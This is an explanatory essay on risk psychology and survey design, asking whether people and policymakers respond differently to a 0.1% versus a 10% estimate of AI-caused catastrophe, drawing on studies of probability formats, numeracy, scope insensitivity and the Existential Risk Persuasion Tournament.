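The question format may contribute to the split. McClelland and colleagues let people name any price. When Ganderton and colleagues (2000) instead asked people whether they would buy insurance at a given price, the probability of the loss influenced their decisions most. An open question requires people to come up with a figure, and zero is an easy choice. A vote on an AI bill is more like the yes-or-no version, since legislators decide on a policy whose cost someone else has already set.

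*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* is closer to the AI case in another respect, because some of its probabilities were ambiguous, as p(doom) is. When the researchers multiplied an ambiguous probability by 1,000, the amount people would pay for insurance hardly changed. That amount depended much more on how worried people were than on how likely they thought the loss was. This is some of the strongest laboratory evidence that people might treat 0.1% and 10% alike. However, the experiment used only very small probabilities, so the result may not extend to one as large as 10%.

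### "5%", "1 in 20" and "5 in 100"

The expressions "5%", "1 in 20" and "5 in 100" describe the same risk but don't feel the same. In *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, a review of research on risk communication, Schneider, Kerr and colleagues (2023) report that people generally see a percentage as less risky than the equivalent frequency. A frequency with small numbers also seems less risky than an equivalent one with large numbers, so "1 in 20" sounds safer than "10 in 200". Of the three expressions, then, "5%" should sound safest and "5 in 100" most dangerous.

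Psychologists call the second effect denominator neglect. People notice the number of bad cases and pay too little attention to the total they come from. In a 1997 experiment by Kimihiko Yamagishi, which *The Affect Heuristic* cites, people rated a cause of death as more dangerous when it killed 1,286 of every 10,000 people than when it killed 24.14 of every 100, although the second rate is nearly twice as high.

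One explanation is that a frequency makes people picture individuals. LitCharts' guide to Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* gives his example of a vaccine with a 0.001% risk of permanent disability. It seems much safer than a vaccine that will permanently disable one of every 100,000 children, even though the risk is the same, because the second description brings a particular child to mind.

Schneider and colleagues suggest using frequencies for risks below 1%, where percentages need decimals. But they warn against comparing risks written as "1 in X", because some readers think a bigger X means a larger risk when it means a smaller one. They recommend using the same denominator throughout and giving the percentage as well. The two AI estimates would then become "1 in 1,000, or 0.1%" and "100 in 1,000, or 10%". This makes the hundredfold difference easy to see, although "100 in 1,000"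 will probably also sound worse than "10%" alone.

Percentages are sometimes clearer than frequencies. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (Raftery, 2014) reviews weather experiments, including one in which people understood "10% chance" better than "1 time in 10". In other experiments, the format made little difference. It mattered much more whether the wording matched the decision. People deciding whether to issue a warning for winds above 20 knots made few errors when they saw the probability of winds above that speed, but far more when they saw the probability of winds below it. This suggests that a policymaker deciding whether to prevent an AI catastrophe would do better with "a 10% chance of catastrophe" than with "a 90% chance of avoiding one".

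Expressing p(doom) as a frequency has a further problem because there is only one future. "One in ten people who take this drug will have a side effect" describes an actual group of people, but "one in ten" for human extinction has to refer to imagined futures. A hurried reader could take it to mean that one in ten people will die.

Forecast designers can also leave out small risks. Raftery helped to create a public weather website that left the space blank when the probability of events such as freezing temperatures or heavy rain was below 5%. That is sensible when a mistake does little harm. A display of AI risks that followed the same rule would show a 10% chance of extinction but omit a 0.1% chance.

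### Numeracy

Some people don't understand probabilities well enough to compare them. In 2001, Isaac Lipkus and colleagues published a widely used numeracy test with 11 questions on chances and percentages. One question asks which is the biggest risk of getting a disease: 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10. Roughly four in five of their participants, most of them well educated, answered correctly. Only about one in five could convert a 1-in-1,000 chance to a percentage. Newspaper readers may therefore find it hard to compare one expert's estimate reported as "0.1%" with another's reported as "1 in 10".

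Ellen Peters and colleagues (2006) used the same test to divide participants into a more numerate and a less numerate group. In one task, some participants read that 10% of patients like a certain psychiatric patient commit an act of violence, while others read that 10 in every 100 do. Less numerate participants rated the risk lower when it was given as a percentage, while more numerate participants gave similar ratings in both cases. In another task, participants could win a prize by drawing a coloured jelly bean from either a bowl with 1 coloured bean among 10 or a bowl with 9 among 100. A third of the less numerate group chose the second bowl, which had worse odds, compared with 5% of the more numerate group.

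Numeracy doesn't prevent every error. The more numerate participants found a bet with a 7-in-36 chance of winning $9 more attractive when they would otherwise lose five cents than when they would otherwise lose nothing. Peters and colleagues argue that the $9 felt good because participants could compare it with the tiny loss. Numerate people can evidently draw feelings from numbers, which may help explain why they respond more to differences in probability.

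Other researchers have fitted weighting curves to people with different levels of numeracy. Jakub Traczyk and Kamil Fulawka (2016) showed people either frightening or neutral images before they made insurance decisions. The frightening images bent the curve further away from the true probabilities, but only among less numerate people. Philip Millroth and Peter Juslin (2015) asked people to price gambles whose probabilities appeared as decimals, as frequencies out of 100 or as frequencies out of 10,000. The format changed the fitted curves, and its effect on people's prices depended on their numeracy. Part of what looks like an attitude to risk may therefore be difficulty understanding the number.

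These results suggest that a frightening article about AI would make some readers' responses much less sensitive to probability, while affecting other readers less. They don't show that teaching people arithmetic would fix this, because the researchers measured numeracy but did not change it. Numerate people also tend to have more education, which could account for some of the difference.

### What a comparison changes

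Many of the results showing the least sensitivity to probability come from people who judged one risk on its own, so the test may be unfair. Christopher Hsee, who co-wrote the shock study, has argued that some qualities are easy to judge alone while others mean little without a comparison. According to *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, the qualities that need a comparison are almost always numerical. People who judge options side by side also take longer and rely less on emotion.

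A replication reported in *Choice Bracketing revisited* partly supports this idea. In Hsee's original test, people considered two programmers for a job, one with better grades and one who had written more programs. In the replication, people who saw only one candidate valued the two differently, but the gap disappeared among people who saw both. People apparently gave the number of programs more weight when they had another number to compare it with. The preference did not reverse completely, but the reversal in Hsee's own data was not statistically significant either.

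However, people do not respond to probabilities proportionally even when they can compare them. The graduate students whose choices produced Tversky and Kahneman's curve saw many probabilities in each session, and the weights they gave them still departed from the true probabilities. Valuation surveys that show each person several risks often find that the amount people will pay rises much less than the risk does. In Pachur and colleagues' experiments, students saw the different probabilities of two drugs' side effects at every choice, and many still chose as if only the side effects mattered. Seeing two small risks separately therefore explains why people may fail to rank them, but it doesn't explain why a hundredfold difference has so little effect when people see both.

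Sunstein describes experiments on nuclear waste and radon, a natural radioactive gas, which suggest that comparing a risk with normal levels only partly reduces the effect of outrage. People responded the same way to a 1 in 100,000 risk from nuclear waste as to a 1 in a million risk. They also saw nuclear waste as much more threatening than radon when the risks were equal. Outrage at nuclear waste affected their responses almost as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. After the researchers compared the risks with normal levels, outrage had nearly the same effect as a 2,000-fold increase in risk. If people feel similar outrage at AI companies, it could easily outweigh the hundredfold difference between a 0.1% and a 10% chance of catastrophe.

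Comparing two estimates of the same risk is also different from comparing two separate risks. Sunstein cites a study by the economist Kip Viscusi in which people received a high estimate of a danger from one source and a low estimate from another. They treated the high estimate as more informative, whether it came from government or industry. Someone who reads that one expert puts p(doom) at 0.1% and another at 10% may therefore settle on a figure closer to 10%. They can see that the figures differ, but the lower one has little influence on what they think should happen.

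Side-by-side experiments may even exaggerate people's sensitivity to probability, because participants who see both figures can guess that the researcher expects different answers. A person who reads a single headline about AI risk is like a participant who judges the chemical plant alone. An official whose briefing lists several estimates is more likely to notice the difference between them.

### Applying the results to AI

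None of these experiments compares one in a thousand with one in ten. The table shows how far apart the probabilities were in the experiments that allow a simple comparison.

| What people might suffer | Probabilities | How much larger the risk was | How much larger the response was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of $20 | 1% and 99% | 99 times | 18 times |
| Electric shock | 1% and 99% | 99 times | 1.4 times |
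| Chemical accident | 1 in 68,000 and 1 in 650 | 105 times | About the same |
| Cancer, described plainly | 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 | 10 times | 2.7 times |
| Cancer, described vividly | 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 | 10 times | 1.8 times |

The shock study compares a small chance with near-certainty, and the chemical and cancer studies compare risks that most people would call tiny, so a 10% risk fits neither comparison. The drug choices in Pachur and colleagues' studies cover most of the relevant range, with probabilities from 0.5% to 100%. But they were designed to reveal which rule people followed, so they don't show how much more weight people give a 10% risk than a 0.5% one.

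The chemical plant risks are close to the AI estimates once those are converted to annual risks. A 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100, spread evenly over 74 years, is about 1 in 700 a year, and a 0.1% chance is about 1 in 74,000. These are almost the same as the chemical plant risks of 1 in 650 and 1 in 68,000, for which people would pay similar premiums. Giving p(doom) as an annual risk could therefore hide a difference that the total to 2100 would make obvious. The choice of period matters for other dangers too. Sunstein cites a study in which 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt after learning that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip. Over 50,000 trips, the chance is more than 1%.

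Most of these dangers would also affect only the person answering or their neighbourhood, and the participants were often students. People in these experiments could pay to escape a shock or insure against an accident, but individuals can't pay to escape human extinction, and insurance against it would be worthless. Someone who would pay the same small amount whether the probability of extinction was small or large might doubt that their money would make any difference.

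## What people would pay for smaller and larger reductions in risk

A government can reduce a shared danger and charge people for the protection through taxes or higher prices. Economists estimate what such protection is worth to people with contingent valuation surveys, which ask what they would pay for something that nobody sells, such as cleaner air. Because the answers are sums of money, these surveys can test for proportional sensitivity.

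### Why payment should rise with the reduction in risk

Suppose someone would pay $500 for a device that lowers their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. A device that lowers it by 2 in 10,000 should be worth almost $1,000 to them. The second 1 in 10,000 does them as much good as the first, and spending $500 has made them only slightly poorer. Economists divide the payment by the reduction in risk to get the "value of a statistical life":

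value of a statistical life = payment ÷ reduction in the probability of death.

If 10,000 people would each pay $500 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $5 million to prevent one expected death among them. This total is called the value of a statistical life. The US Environmental Protection Agency has used this measure to decide whether regulations are worth their cost. According to the Environmental Law Institute's *Valuing Health for Environmental Policy with Special Emphasis on Children's Health Issues* (1999), the agency's central estimate was $5.8 million, based on 26 wage and survey studies.

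If the person offered $500 for either device, the second answer would imply a value of only $2.5 million. A researcher could then get a higher value of life just by asking about a smaller reduction in risk.

When a risk is large, people can't pay in proportion to it because they don't have enough money. At $5 million per statistical life, removing a 0.1% risk of death is worth $5,000 and removing a 10% risk is worth $500,000, which few people could pay. Someone who offers $5,000 to remove the smaller risk and only ten times as much, $50,000, to remove the larger one may be offering everything they have.

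### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The best-known failure of these surveys followed the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* spill, which released about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Exxon then hired economists to test whether surveys could reliably price environmental damage. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked shoppers at two malls in Georgia how much they would pay, through higher prices, to put wire nets over ponds of waste oil where migrating birds were dying. Each shopper read one of three figures for how many birds the nets would save.

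| Birds saved | Mean payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. People valued a hundred times as many birds hardly more than the smallest number, a pattern called scope insensitivity. Exxon stood to gain from discrediting the method, but Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass "such a simple test". The researchers excluded 29% of the 1,205 answers, mostly because people named no sum or gave zero in protest, but they report that less strict exclusions led to the same conclusion.

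Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch proposed that people who answer such questions are paying for the moral satisfaction of supporting a good cause, which doesn't depend on the number of birds. A survey on AI could have the same problem if people offered $50 to "help prevent extinction" regardless of how much a policy would reduce the risk.

A less damaging explanation is that shoppers paid attention to the percentages in the questionnaires. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, points out that the three numbers were also described as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, which would have made saving 2,000 birds seem little different from saving 200,000.

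### Air bags and 25,000 dots

Surveys on the risk of death test how sensitive people are to probability itself. James Hammitt and John Graham asked people what they would pay for air bags that reduced their risk of dying by different amounts. According to a summary by Alan Krupnick and colleagues in the Environmental Law Institute volume, people would pay only 23% more for a reduction of 10 in 10,000 than for one of 5 in 10,000. If payment were proportional to the reduction, they would pay about 100% more. When the initial risks were larger, they would pay only 6% more for a reduction of 15 in 10,000 than for one of 10 in 10,000, instead of 50% more.

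Part of the problem was that people didn't understand the numbers. In the same study, 32% of respondents didn't know that 5 in 100,000 is smaller than 1 in 10,000. Hammitt and Graham tried to help by comparing probabilities to minutes in a year, so that a risk of 20 in 100,000 became 105 minutes, but this made people no more sensitive to the size of the reduction.

Pictures worked better. Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001), in *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction*, posted one of three visual aids to each of three groups before interviewing them by telephone. A fourth group received no visual aid. Two of the aids were ladders of risks that included familiar dangers such as lightning and fires. One ladder had a linear scale and the other had a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step multiplies the risk by the same factor. The third aid was a large sheet of 25,000 dots.

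Some participants read that a side-impact air bag would cut their annual risk of dying in a crash from 2.5 to 1.5 in 10,000. Others read that it would cut the risk from 2.0 to 1.5 in 10,000, a reduction half as large. If people responded proportionally, those offered the larger reduction would pay about twice as much. The table gives preliminary results from 1,104 interviews. The last column extrapolates to a hundredfold difference between the reductions, assuming that payment keeps rising by the same factor each time the reduction doubles.

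| Visual aid | Payment for the larger reduction ÷ payment for the smaller | Same ratio for a hundredfold difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 2 |
| Linear scale | 1.37 | 8 |
| Logarithmic scale | 1.65 | 28 |
| 25,000 dots | 1.92 | 76 |

The last column extrapolates far beyond the data, but it shows how a modest shortfall at each doubling adds up. In the published analysis, Corso and colleagues found that people would pay more for larger reductions in risk in all three groups given a visual aid, but not in the group without one. The increase was consistent with proportionality only in the groups shown the dots or the logarithmic scale.

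"Consistent with proportionality" is a weaker result than it sounds because, given the standard errors in the preliminary data, the true ratio for the dots could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 2.9. The dots' advantage over the logarithmic scale could easily be due to chance, and even their advantage over no aid falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Still, two different pictures brought people's answers close to proportional, so their earlier insensitivity was probably not a fixed attitude to risk.

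Dots should work even better for the two AI estimates, because a 0.1% risk would be 25 dots on the same sheet and a 10% risk would be 2,500. The two air-bag reductions are only 1.25 and 2.5 dots.

### Passing a scope test

Carson argues that scope insensitivity comes from badly designed surveys rather than anything basic about how people value things. He lists more than 30 studies in which separate groups placed statistically significantly different values on different amounts of a good. Some of these studies varied the amount of risk in surveys on pesticide residues, drinking water and hazardous waste. *The Willingness To Pay for Mortality Risk Reductions* (Alberini, Krupnick and colleagues, 2001) likewise found that people in Canada and the United States would pay more for larger reductions in their risk of death.

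Some of the apparent failures have sensible explanations. In one survey, people valued saving all of Kentucky's horse farms less than saving 75% of them, probably because they didn't believe anyone could save them all. A survey about eliminating the risk from AI could fail for the same reason. In a study of Mono Lake in California, people placed a high value on two increases in the water level but much less on a third, evidently because it would have toppled many of the lake's rock towers.

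Carson makes a convincing case against the claim that people always ignore quantity. But a list of successful studies can't show how many failures went unpublished, and Carson acknowledges that some early surveys on food safety found no link between the size of the risk and what people would pay. Results are still mixed. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, asked people in Norway what they would pay to prevent Arctic oil spills of four different sizes, and their main analysis was ambiguous about whether people would pay more to prevent larger spills.

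A survey can also pass a scope test when payments are far from proportional to the risk reduction, because passing requires only that people pay significantly more for the larger reduction. With enough participants, even a 5% difference would be statistically significant. In the air-bag study, payment for the larger reduction was 1.48 times payment for the smaller across all 1,104 preliminary interviews. That ratio is significantly more than 1 but also significantly less than the 2 that proportionality would require.

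One of Carson's own examples shows this even more clearly. David Schkade and John Payne gave the bird questionnaire to 87 people who thought aloud as they answered. They found that the number of birds had no significant effect on what people would pay, but Carson reanalysed their data and found one. His equation implies that people would pay only about twice as much to save 200,000 birds as to save 2,000. If people responded to p(doom) in the same way, a hundredfold difference between experts' estimates would only about double what people would pay.

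Carson makes the fair reply that economic theory doesn't determine how much more people should pay to save extra birds. Someone may reasonably care most about the first few thousand. That reply doesn't work for small reductions in a person's own risk of death, because a second reduction of 1 in 10,000 is worth nearly as much as the first.

Kevin Boyle, who co-wrote the bird study, wrote in 2010 that such tests require more of people than shopping does, because shoppers can compare products before they choose. Researchers increasingly use surveys that show several options side by side. Responses to these surveys tend to be more sensitive to scope, though Boyle cites evidence that they may also exaggerate what people would really pay.

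### Extinction and near-extinction

How much people value lowering p(doom) also depends on how bad they think the catastrophe would be. The philosopher Derek Parfit considered extinction far worse than a disaster that kills almost everyone, because survivors could rebuild and humanity could still have a long future. He expected most people to disagree.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or between the last two. People who chose the last two found extinction "uniquely bad". Other participants answered modified versions of the question.

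| Version of the question | Britons who found extinction uniquely bad | Americans who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survival leads to a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

The answers to the basic version are not a case of scope insensitivity, because someone who counts every death equally should find the step from no deaths to 80% worse than the step from 80% to 100%. The first step kills four times as many people. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and give little thought to the future that extinction would prevent. When the researchers drew attention to that future in the question, many more people found extinction uniquely bad.

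People who give weight to that future should have a lower break-even probability for any policy, so they are more likely to support a costly one at both 0.1% and 10%.

### How likely extinction would have to be

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people how likely human extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should be society's very highest priority. The median American answer was 30%, while the median American estimate of the actual chance was 5%. In China the medians were 40% and 15%. The questions covered extinction from any cause, not AI in particular. Risks of 0.1% and 10% both fall below the median American threshold.

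People's priorities may not follow these thresholds. In the same American survey, 71% of respondents gave a threshold above their own estimate of the risk, yet 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority, so at least a third must have done both.

An experiment with 1,000 Americans casts further doubt on the thresholds. Half of the participants were first asked how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority. Answering this question lowered their median threshold for human extinction to 9.5%, compared with 20% in the other group. At the lower threshold, a 10% risk of extinction would be just high enough to become the top priority, and a 0.1% risk would still be far too low. But the two groups gave similar answers when they chose how to divide resources between reducing extinction risk and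 issues such as healthcare and education. Coleman and colleagues conclude that people don't base their priorities mainly on their stated probabilities and thresholds. Because the experiment changed the threshold and not the risk, it can't show how people would react to a higher or lower p(doom).

Participants in the first American survey also said what share of the world's income should go towards reducing extinction risk. The median answer was 11%, compared with the 2% they thought it currently received. The question didn't specify how much the money would reduce the risk, so the answers can't show whether people would pay more for a larger reduction.

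### Paying for a lower risk from AI

No published survey appears to have asked people what they would pay for reductions of different sizes in the risk of extinction from AI. The available figures come from economists' calculations. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* uses the value US policymakers place on a life, roughly $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per person. If the danger falls within the next two decades, that value could justify spending 5% of national output every year to reduce it. In Growiec and Prettner's model, the social planner would give up at least 70% of yearly consumption to remove an immediate 10% risk of extinction.

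The first calculation multiplies the value of a life by the risk, which assumes that people would pay in proportion to the risk. Most surveys find that they would not. The calculation also takes a value that researchers usually estimate from tiny risks and applies it to a 1% risk, for which the payment would exceed many people's annual income.

A survey could avoid that problem by asking about a policy that removes only a thousandth of the risk. If p(doom) is 10%, the policy lowers each person's chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, which is worth $1,000 at $10 million per life. If p(doom) is 0.1%, the reduction is 1 in a million, which is worth $10. Most people could afford either sum, so limited income would not prevent them from offering 100 times as much for the larger reduction. Corso and colleagues tested a reduction of that larger size with air bags. Their sheet of dots could not show the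 smaller reduction, which would be a fortieth of a dot, but a logarithmic scale could show both.

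## How the format of the question changes the estimates people give

In the payment surveys, people were told how large a risk was. In other surveys, people state the probability themselves, which produces a p(doom) that newspapers and politicians can quote. Their answers depend heavily on the question's format. In one case, changing the format lowered the public's typical estimate by a factor of 600,000.

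### From 2% to one in 30 million

That case comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together superforecasters and experts on the various risks from June to October, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. For comparison, the institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. Ezra Karger told 80,000 Hours that his first thought was that the institute could have just asked random people on the internet.

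The institute then asked people from the same sample a different question. It first showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of each catastrophe.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after the examples | How many times smaller |
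|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With about eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a chance of 1 in 30 million means about 270. A government that wanted its AI policy to reflect the public's estimate could justify either an enormous programme or almost nothing, depending on which question it asked. The two estimates differ by a factor of 600,000, far more than the hundredfold difference between one in a thousand and one in ten.

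Estimates of AI risk relative to total risk changed much less. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second. A ratio of medians is only a rough guide, but people seem to have had a steadier idea of how AI compares with other dangers than of how likely any of them is.

It is unclear which answer, if either, people believed. They may have meant "very unlikely" both times and chosen a number to convey it, as fuzzy-trace theory would predict. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. In his paraphrase of a *New York Times* podcast, she said she had to be an optimist about the chance of AI causing extinction, and then put it at "maybe like 15%". Someone who saw only the number would place her much closer to the concerned experts in the adversarial collaboration, who began at 25%, than to the sceptics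 at 0.1%.

There are reasons to doubt both of the public's figures. People tend to overestimate small shares when they answer in percentages. *Some notes on probability judgement* (2025) calls it entirely predictable that Americans will greatly overestimate the proportion of adults who are transgender and underestimate the proportion who own a car. Noise alone could also produce an answer of 2%, as in Costello and Watts's model.

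The survey's median estimate of one in 30 million requires extraordinary confidence that AI won't cause extinction. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance that the median superforecaster's 0.38% is right, and otherwise considers extinction from AI impossible. Their estimate should then be 0.0038%, or about 1 in 26,000, which is more than a thousand times the survey's median.

### Odds or examples

The follow-up survey changed both the format of the answer and the examples that came before it, so either change could have lowered the estimates.

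Very small probabilities are awkward to write as percentages. One in 30 million is 0.0000033%, and few people would think to type that. In the 1-in-X format, a smaller probability only takes a few more zeros, and people are used to seeing long odds for lotteries. The format may also make a given risk feel larger. The psychologist Miroslav Sirota describes a "1-in-X effect", in which 1 in 12 seems more likely than 3 in 36. Someone who wants to express a negligible risk might choose a larger X to compensate, but this could explain only a little of a 600,000-fold change.

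Asking for a percentage doesn't stop people from giving small answers, however. In the tournament's public survey, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.001%, so people could evidently use decimals when they thought a risk was remote enough.

The examples may matter more, because they showed people how far the scale extends and perhaps suggested that human extinction belongs near the bottom. Karger said the institute later repeated the exercise without the lowest examples, and several people chose the lowest one left. This is good evidence that some answers depended on the list, although Karger didn't say how many people did this. He pointed out that they could be badly miscalibrated or just trying to say that the risk is very low.

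Asking the same people twice creates another problem. Someone who answers 2%, then sees a page of rare events and the same question again, may conclude that the researchers thought 2% was too high.

A better experiment would assign new participants at random to four groups:

| | No examples | Examples down to 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as a percentage | Group A | Group B |
| Answer as "1 in X" | Group C | Group D |

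Comparing group A with group C would isolate the effect of the format, and comparing it with group B would isolate that of the examples. The examples should use the same notation as the answer, so group B would read that the lifetime chance of dying from lightning is about 0.0003%. If the format alone divided the median by 1,000, the examples alone divided it by 600, and the two effects were independent, group D's median would be group A's divided by 600,000. A larger or smaller drop would mean that the examples affect people who answer in odds differently from people who answer in percentages.

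Two more groups could see only common events, such as a coin toss or a 1-in-100 risk, to test whether examples of any kind lower the estimates or only examples of rare events do. All the groups should also estimate risks whose probabilities are known, because a format that produces lower estimates is not necessarily more accurate.

None of this would show whether the format changes what people want done about AI. To find out, the researchers would have to ask each group afterwards what costs they would accept to reduce the risk. Coleman and colleagues halved people's stated threshold for making extinction prevention the top priority without changing how they divided resources, so a format could plausibly change the estimates by several orders of magnitude but leave policy preferences the same. Karger raised the possibility that people's beliefs about what to do "vary a lot or don't vary at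 all" with the format.

### Whether experts would change their answers

When Karger spoke in September 2024, the institute had not tried the second format on superforecasters or experts. The effect on them would probably be smaller, because many of the experts had settled views about AI before the tournament began and superforecasters have a lot of practice with probabilities. Percentages didn't prevent superforecasters from giving tiny figures, since their answers on extinction from AI by 2100 differed by many orders of magnitude and some answered exactly zero.

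The AI experts' answers were more like the public's first answers. All but two of the 29 were spread between about one in a thousand and near certainty. This range could reflect what the experts know about AI or the range of numbers that people usually express as percentages.

The new format would matter even if it changed experts' estimates much less than the public's. If it lowered the AI experts' median by a factor of 30, the median would fall from 3% to one in a thousand. Articles that cite the experts' median as a reason to take AI risk seriously would then be citing a number from the sceptical end of the debate, even though nobody had learned anything new about AI.

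### Looking for a better format

The institute's researchers knew before the tournament that the way they asked for probabilities could affect the answers. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) included a section on choosing tools for eliciting probabilities. But the tournament used the standard approach, and Karger later said it had largely papered over such questions.

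Pavel Atanasov has since led an experiment at the institute on how people forecast events with low and moderate probabilities. Karger said in 2024 that some question formats were producing more accurate forecasts than others, though he did not say which. He added that only a few hundred people had taken part so far and that the result might not hold up.

Karger demonstrated one method on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, by asking her for the chance that a person in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed that it was below one in a million. Karger then told her that the chance of dying from lightning was around 1 in 300,000, and she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000, so her first guess was too low by a factor of at least 20 and her second by a factor of about 1.4. The lightning figure raised her estimate, whereas the list of examples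 had lowered the public's estimates of extinction. Karger acknowledged that one demonstration can't show that examples improve accuracy in general.

Lightning deaths also have a long statistical record, unlike extinction from AI. Karger suggests working up to the harder question in steps, for example by asking for the chance that a random person will die from lightning 50 years from now. The record is less relevant to that question because technology may change the risk, but it still provides a starting point.

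Rodriguez was in effect comparing two risks, and there is separate evidence that comparisons help. *More-Or-Less Elicitation* describes a method in which people judge whether a quantity is more or less than some value instead of estimating it directly. In four experiments that compared it with eight methods of direct estimation, it produced more accurate best guesses and greatly reduced overconfidence in the ranges people gave. The experiments covered perception, general knowledge and forecasting, but did not focus on small probabilities.

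Asking people whether an AI catastrophe is more or less likely than seven heads in a row from a fair coin could separate the two AI estimates without requiring anyone to produce a number. The chance of seven heads is 1 in 128, or about 0.8%, so someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% should call it less likely, and someone who thinks it is 10% should call it more likely. A series of such questions could narrow the estimate further, although people might still take a hint from the comparisons the researcher chose, as they did from the list of examples.

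Other research has compared two formats for forecasting quantities such as prices or temperatures. One gives people a value and asks for the probability that the quantity will fall below it. The other gives them a probability and asks for the corresponding value, called a quantile. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, tested both on 1,147 people and found the quantile format more reliable. The quantile format can't be used to ask whether extinction will happen, but it can be used to ask when. A survey could ask by what year the cumulative chance of an AI catastrophe will reach one in a thousand and then one in ten, with "never" as a possible answer. The answers would also include dates, whereas many published estimates have no deadline and so can't be compared.

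People may give better estimates by drawing than by typing numbers. *Lay understanding of probability distributions* found that people were more accurate when they built a whole distribution on a graphical interface, from which the researchers calculated averages and ranges, than when they estimated the same statistics directly. For AI, people could colour in dots on a grid of 1,000, where one dot would mean 0.1% and 100 dots would mean 10%. The sheet of dots in the air-bag study helped people respond to small risks that researchers had given them, so it might also help people express their own estimates. But the grid can't show risks between zero and 0.1%, so someone who believes the risk is one in a million would have to colour in either no dots or one dot, which would overstate their estimate a thousandfold.

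Offering only a few answer categories is probably a mistake. The psychologist Barbara Mellers told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that verbal phrases and scales with too few categories make geopolitical forecasts less accurate. Her co-author Jeffrey Friedman added that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events, such as mass atrocities. These results come from forecasters, so they may not apply to members of the public without forecasting experience.

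Forecasters can also be paid for accuracy, but nobody can check a forecast for 2100 soon enough to reward them for it. The tournament therefore also asked participants to predict what superforecasters and other experts would say, and rewarded them for being close. In a separate experiment that Karger describes, 1,500 people forecast near-term events. A third earned nothing for accuracy, a third earned money for matching the outcome, and a third earned money for matching a group of superforecasters. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the unpaid group. For AI, however, rewarding people for matching a reference group can only work as well as that group forecasts, and superforecasters and AI experts disagree about the risk.

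### Two similar questions for AI researchers

The 2023 survey of AI researchers shows that wording can affect specialists' estimates too. The median estimate was 5% when the question asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause extinction or similar disempowerment, and 10% when it asked how likely people's inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome.

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways advances in AI could cause extinction, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Describing a particular cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. Rounding may also have exaggerated the difference, because if many researchers choose between 5% and 10%, a small change in opinion can move the median from one to the other. A twofold difference is minor compared with the effect on the public, but this survey changed only the wording and used percentages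 throughout.

The survey's results also depended on who replied. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, reports a response rate of 15% in its *FAQ* and argues that this compares well with other surveys of AI researchers, including a larger one with a response rate of 4%. But if researchers who worry about extinction were more likely to reply, the medians would be too high under either wording.

These answers are three years old and should not be treated as researchers' views at the end of 2026. The more recent study of 272 experts on AI risks can't update them, because its questions were about harms such as a million deaths within five years.

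### What an average leaves out

Even when everyone answers the same question in the same format, the choice of summary statistic can change the result by a factor of ten or more. When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, collected Americans' estimates of extinction risk from AI, the most common answer was about 1% and the median was about 15%.

Ten invented answers show how this can happen: 1%, 1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 50%, 50% and 80%.

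| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Most common answer | 1% |
| Geometric mean | 9.5% |
| Median | 15% |
| Mean | 24.8% |

The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten answers and takes the tenth root, gives more weight to very small estimates than the ordinary mean does. A newspaper could report that the typical person puts the risk at 1%, or that half of people put it at 15% or more. Readers of either headline would not learn that some people in the group see AI as a remote danger while others expect it to kill everyone.

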